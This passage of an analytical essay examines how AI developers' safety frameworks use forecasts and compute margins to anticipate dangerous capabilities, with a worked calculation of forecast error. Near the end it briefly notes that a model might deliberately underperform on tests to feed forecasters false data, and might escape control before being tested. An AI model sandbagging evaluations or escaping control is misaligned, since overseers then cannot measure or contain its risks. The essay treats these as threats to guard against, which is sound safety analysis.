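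Outsiders will therefore struggle to judge later whether the forecast was right. A checkable version might use AECI. According to one analysis of the Mythos Preview system card, the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year before late 2025, so doubling that rate would mean about 31 points a year. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026. If the company had predicted a score of at least 217 by November 2027, anyone with access to the later scores could have checked the prediction.

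A company still has good reason to give weight to expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. Anthropic's response in this case is limited and does not include a halt to training. It plans to record critical development activity and use AI to monitor it for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research, systematic alignment assessments and further risk reports. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

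### What others require before a run

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. In the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. The requirement for safeguards during development is hard to meet without some kind of forecast, because a company that discovers the rating at the end of a run, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, has already done most of the development.

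In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 revisions use early-warning tests with an alert level meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Like Anthropic's original rule, this approach uses a margin instead of a predicted score, and the margin has to be wide enough to cover the progress models actually make between tests.

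The most explicit promise to use scaling laws is in a template, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, rather than in an AI company's own policy. The template is meant for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, and it leaves blanks for the thresholds and the responsible staff. A developer that adopted it would fit scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to cross each threshold. Staff would regularly give the chief executive forecasts of when the models might cross the thresholds, and would share their estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months.

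For more capable models, the template also calls for a safety case before the developer scales up a leading model. This is a structured argument that the next model will not cross a dangerous threshold unless the necessary safeguards are ready. The evidence would include test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model at work. A third party would have to approve the argument, and the developer could not train beyond the approved limit. Full evaluations would take place after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. METR warns that these measures may be inadequate for companies with the most advanced models.

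Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A company could make this estimate by extrapolating a trend over release dates, without predicting anything about a particular training run.

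None of these documents requires a company to publish a predicted score before training starts, and no company appears to have done so publicly for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Private forecasts do exist. METR lists "forecasts of a future model's metrics" among the material Anthropic gave it, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing them. Anthropic's general reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. A company with that concern could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast before the run and the forecast itself a year later. Readers could then confirm that nobody had altered the forecast, and competitors would not learn its contents in the meantime.

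### How accurate a forecast has to be

Return to the invented developer, with its planned run of 10^24 FLOP, a forecast of 51% and a threshold of 60%. Whether the leaders should worry about the nine-point gap depends on how far such forecasts usually miss. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, ln(S/(1 − S)), where errors of a given size mean about the same thing at any score. The unrounded forecast, 50.6%, has log-odds of 0.023, and the threshold has 0.405. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard error s, then

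P(score above 60%) = 1 − Φ((0.405 − 0.023)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Standard error (log-odds) | 95% range for the score | Chance of exceeding 60% | Highest forecast with at most a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% to 55% | 0.006% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 41% to 60% | 2.8% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 36% to 65% | 10% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 24% to 77% | 26% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 13% to 88% | 35% | 22% |

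The leaders can treat the threshold as out of reach if the standard error is 0.1, but if it is 0.6, the same forecast means roughly a one-in-four chance of crossing it. An error of 0.6 is easy to make, because on this curve it takes an error of only 0.05 in the predicted loss. To get down to 0.1, the developer would have to predict the loss to within about 0.008 and know the S-curve equally well. The four percentage forecasts of agent scores from February 2025 were off by about 0.5 to 1.3.

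The last column gives the resulting decision rule. If the leaders accept at most a 5% chance of an unprepared crossing and the standard error is 0.6, they should refuse any run with a forecast above 36%. On the developer's curve, that limits the run to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, between a seventh and an eighth of the compute at which the central forecast reaches 60%. With a standard error of 0.1, they could use up to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would allow the planned run. An inaccurate forecast therefore reduces the compute the company can use, and in this example the reduction is close to the sixfold margin that Anthropic chose in 2023.

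Five per cent is only one possible limit. If crossing the threshold without safeguards would be ten times as bad as preparing them early, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing is above 10%. The developer should then prepare at a standard error of 0.6, even though the model will probably stay below the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer's earlier forecasts had been 0.5 too low on average, the chance of crossing would be 58% instead of 26%. A developer can discover such a bias only by keeping a record of its forecasts and results. Even then, an estimate of s based on five past errors could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

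### Whether forecasts can be relied on at all

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't reliably forecast the abilities of future models. They question how companies set safety margins. Companies test for milder "precursor" abilities and, if a model lacks them, assume that some further scaling is safe. That assumption holds only if precursors exist, can be measured, and appear early enough for evaluators to find them before the dangerous ability arrives.

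They describe two ways for the margin to fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model crosses it between two tests. Alternatively, both abilities may appear together, perhaps because a third factor produces both. More frequent testing doesn't help in that case. A breakthrough in training or elicitation could have the same effect without any increase in raw compute. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, giving a forecaster false data to extrapolate from.

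These failures matter most for a model that might escape control before anyone has tested the finished version. Barnett and Thiergart add that AI-driven research could raise capabilities faster than human evaluators can keep up. Anthropic's acceleration threshold describes this situation.

The best reply is that a forecaster can measure more than whether a precursor is present. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 used success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, and it held over a thousandfold increase in compute. Fine-tuning a model or counting the steps it completes can also reveal an ability before the model passes the full test. These methods don't remove the objection, because they work only if smaller models show some sign of the ability and the training recipe stays much the same. But they show that the limitation is partly one of measurement, and that "cannot" is too strong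 for abilities that develop gradually.

A forecast can also be useful without being reliable. A 26% chance of crossing a threshold is enough reason to prepare safeguards, and if the model turns out weaker, the company has lost some time and money. The forecast needs to be more reliable when a company uses it to show that a run is safe, as it would in the safety case in METR's template. If an ability appears without warning, the forecast will have been low and the company will have approved the run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as one limitation of its argument that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. Until companies have a record of accurate forecasts for frontier models, Barnett and Thiergart's objection is a strong reason to keep safeguards and later tests even when the predicted score is low, though it gives companies little reason to ignore a high one.
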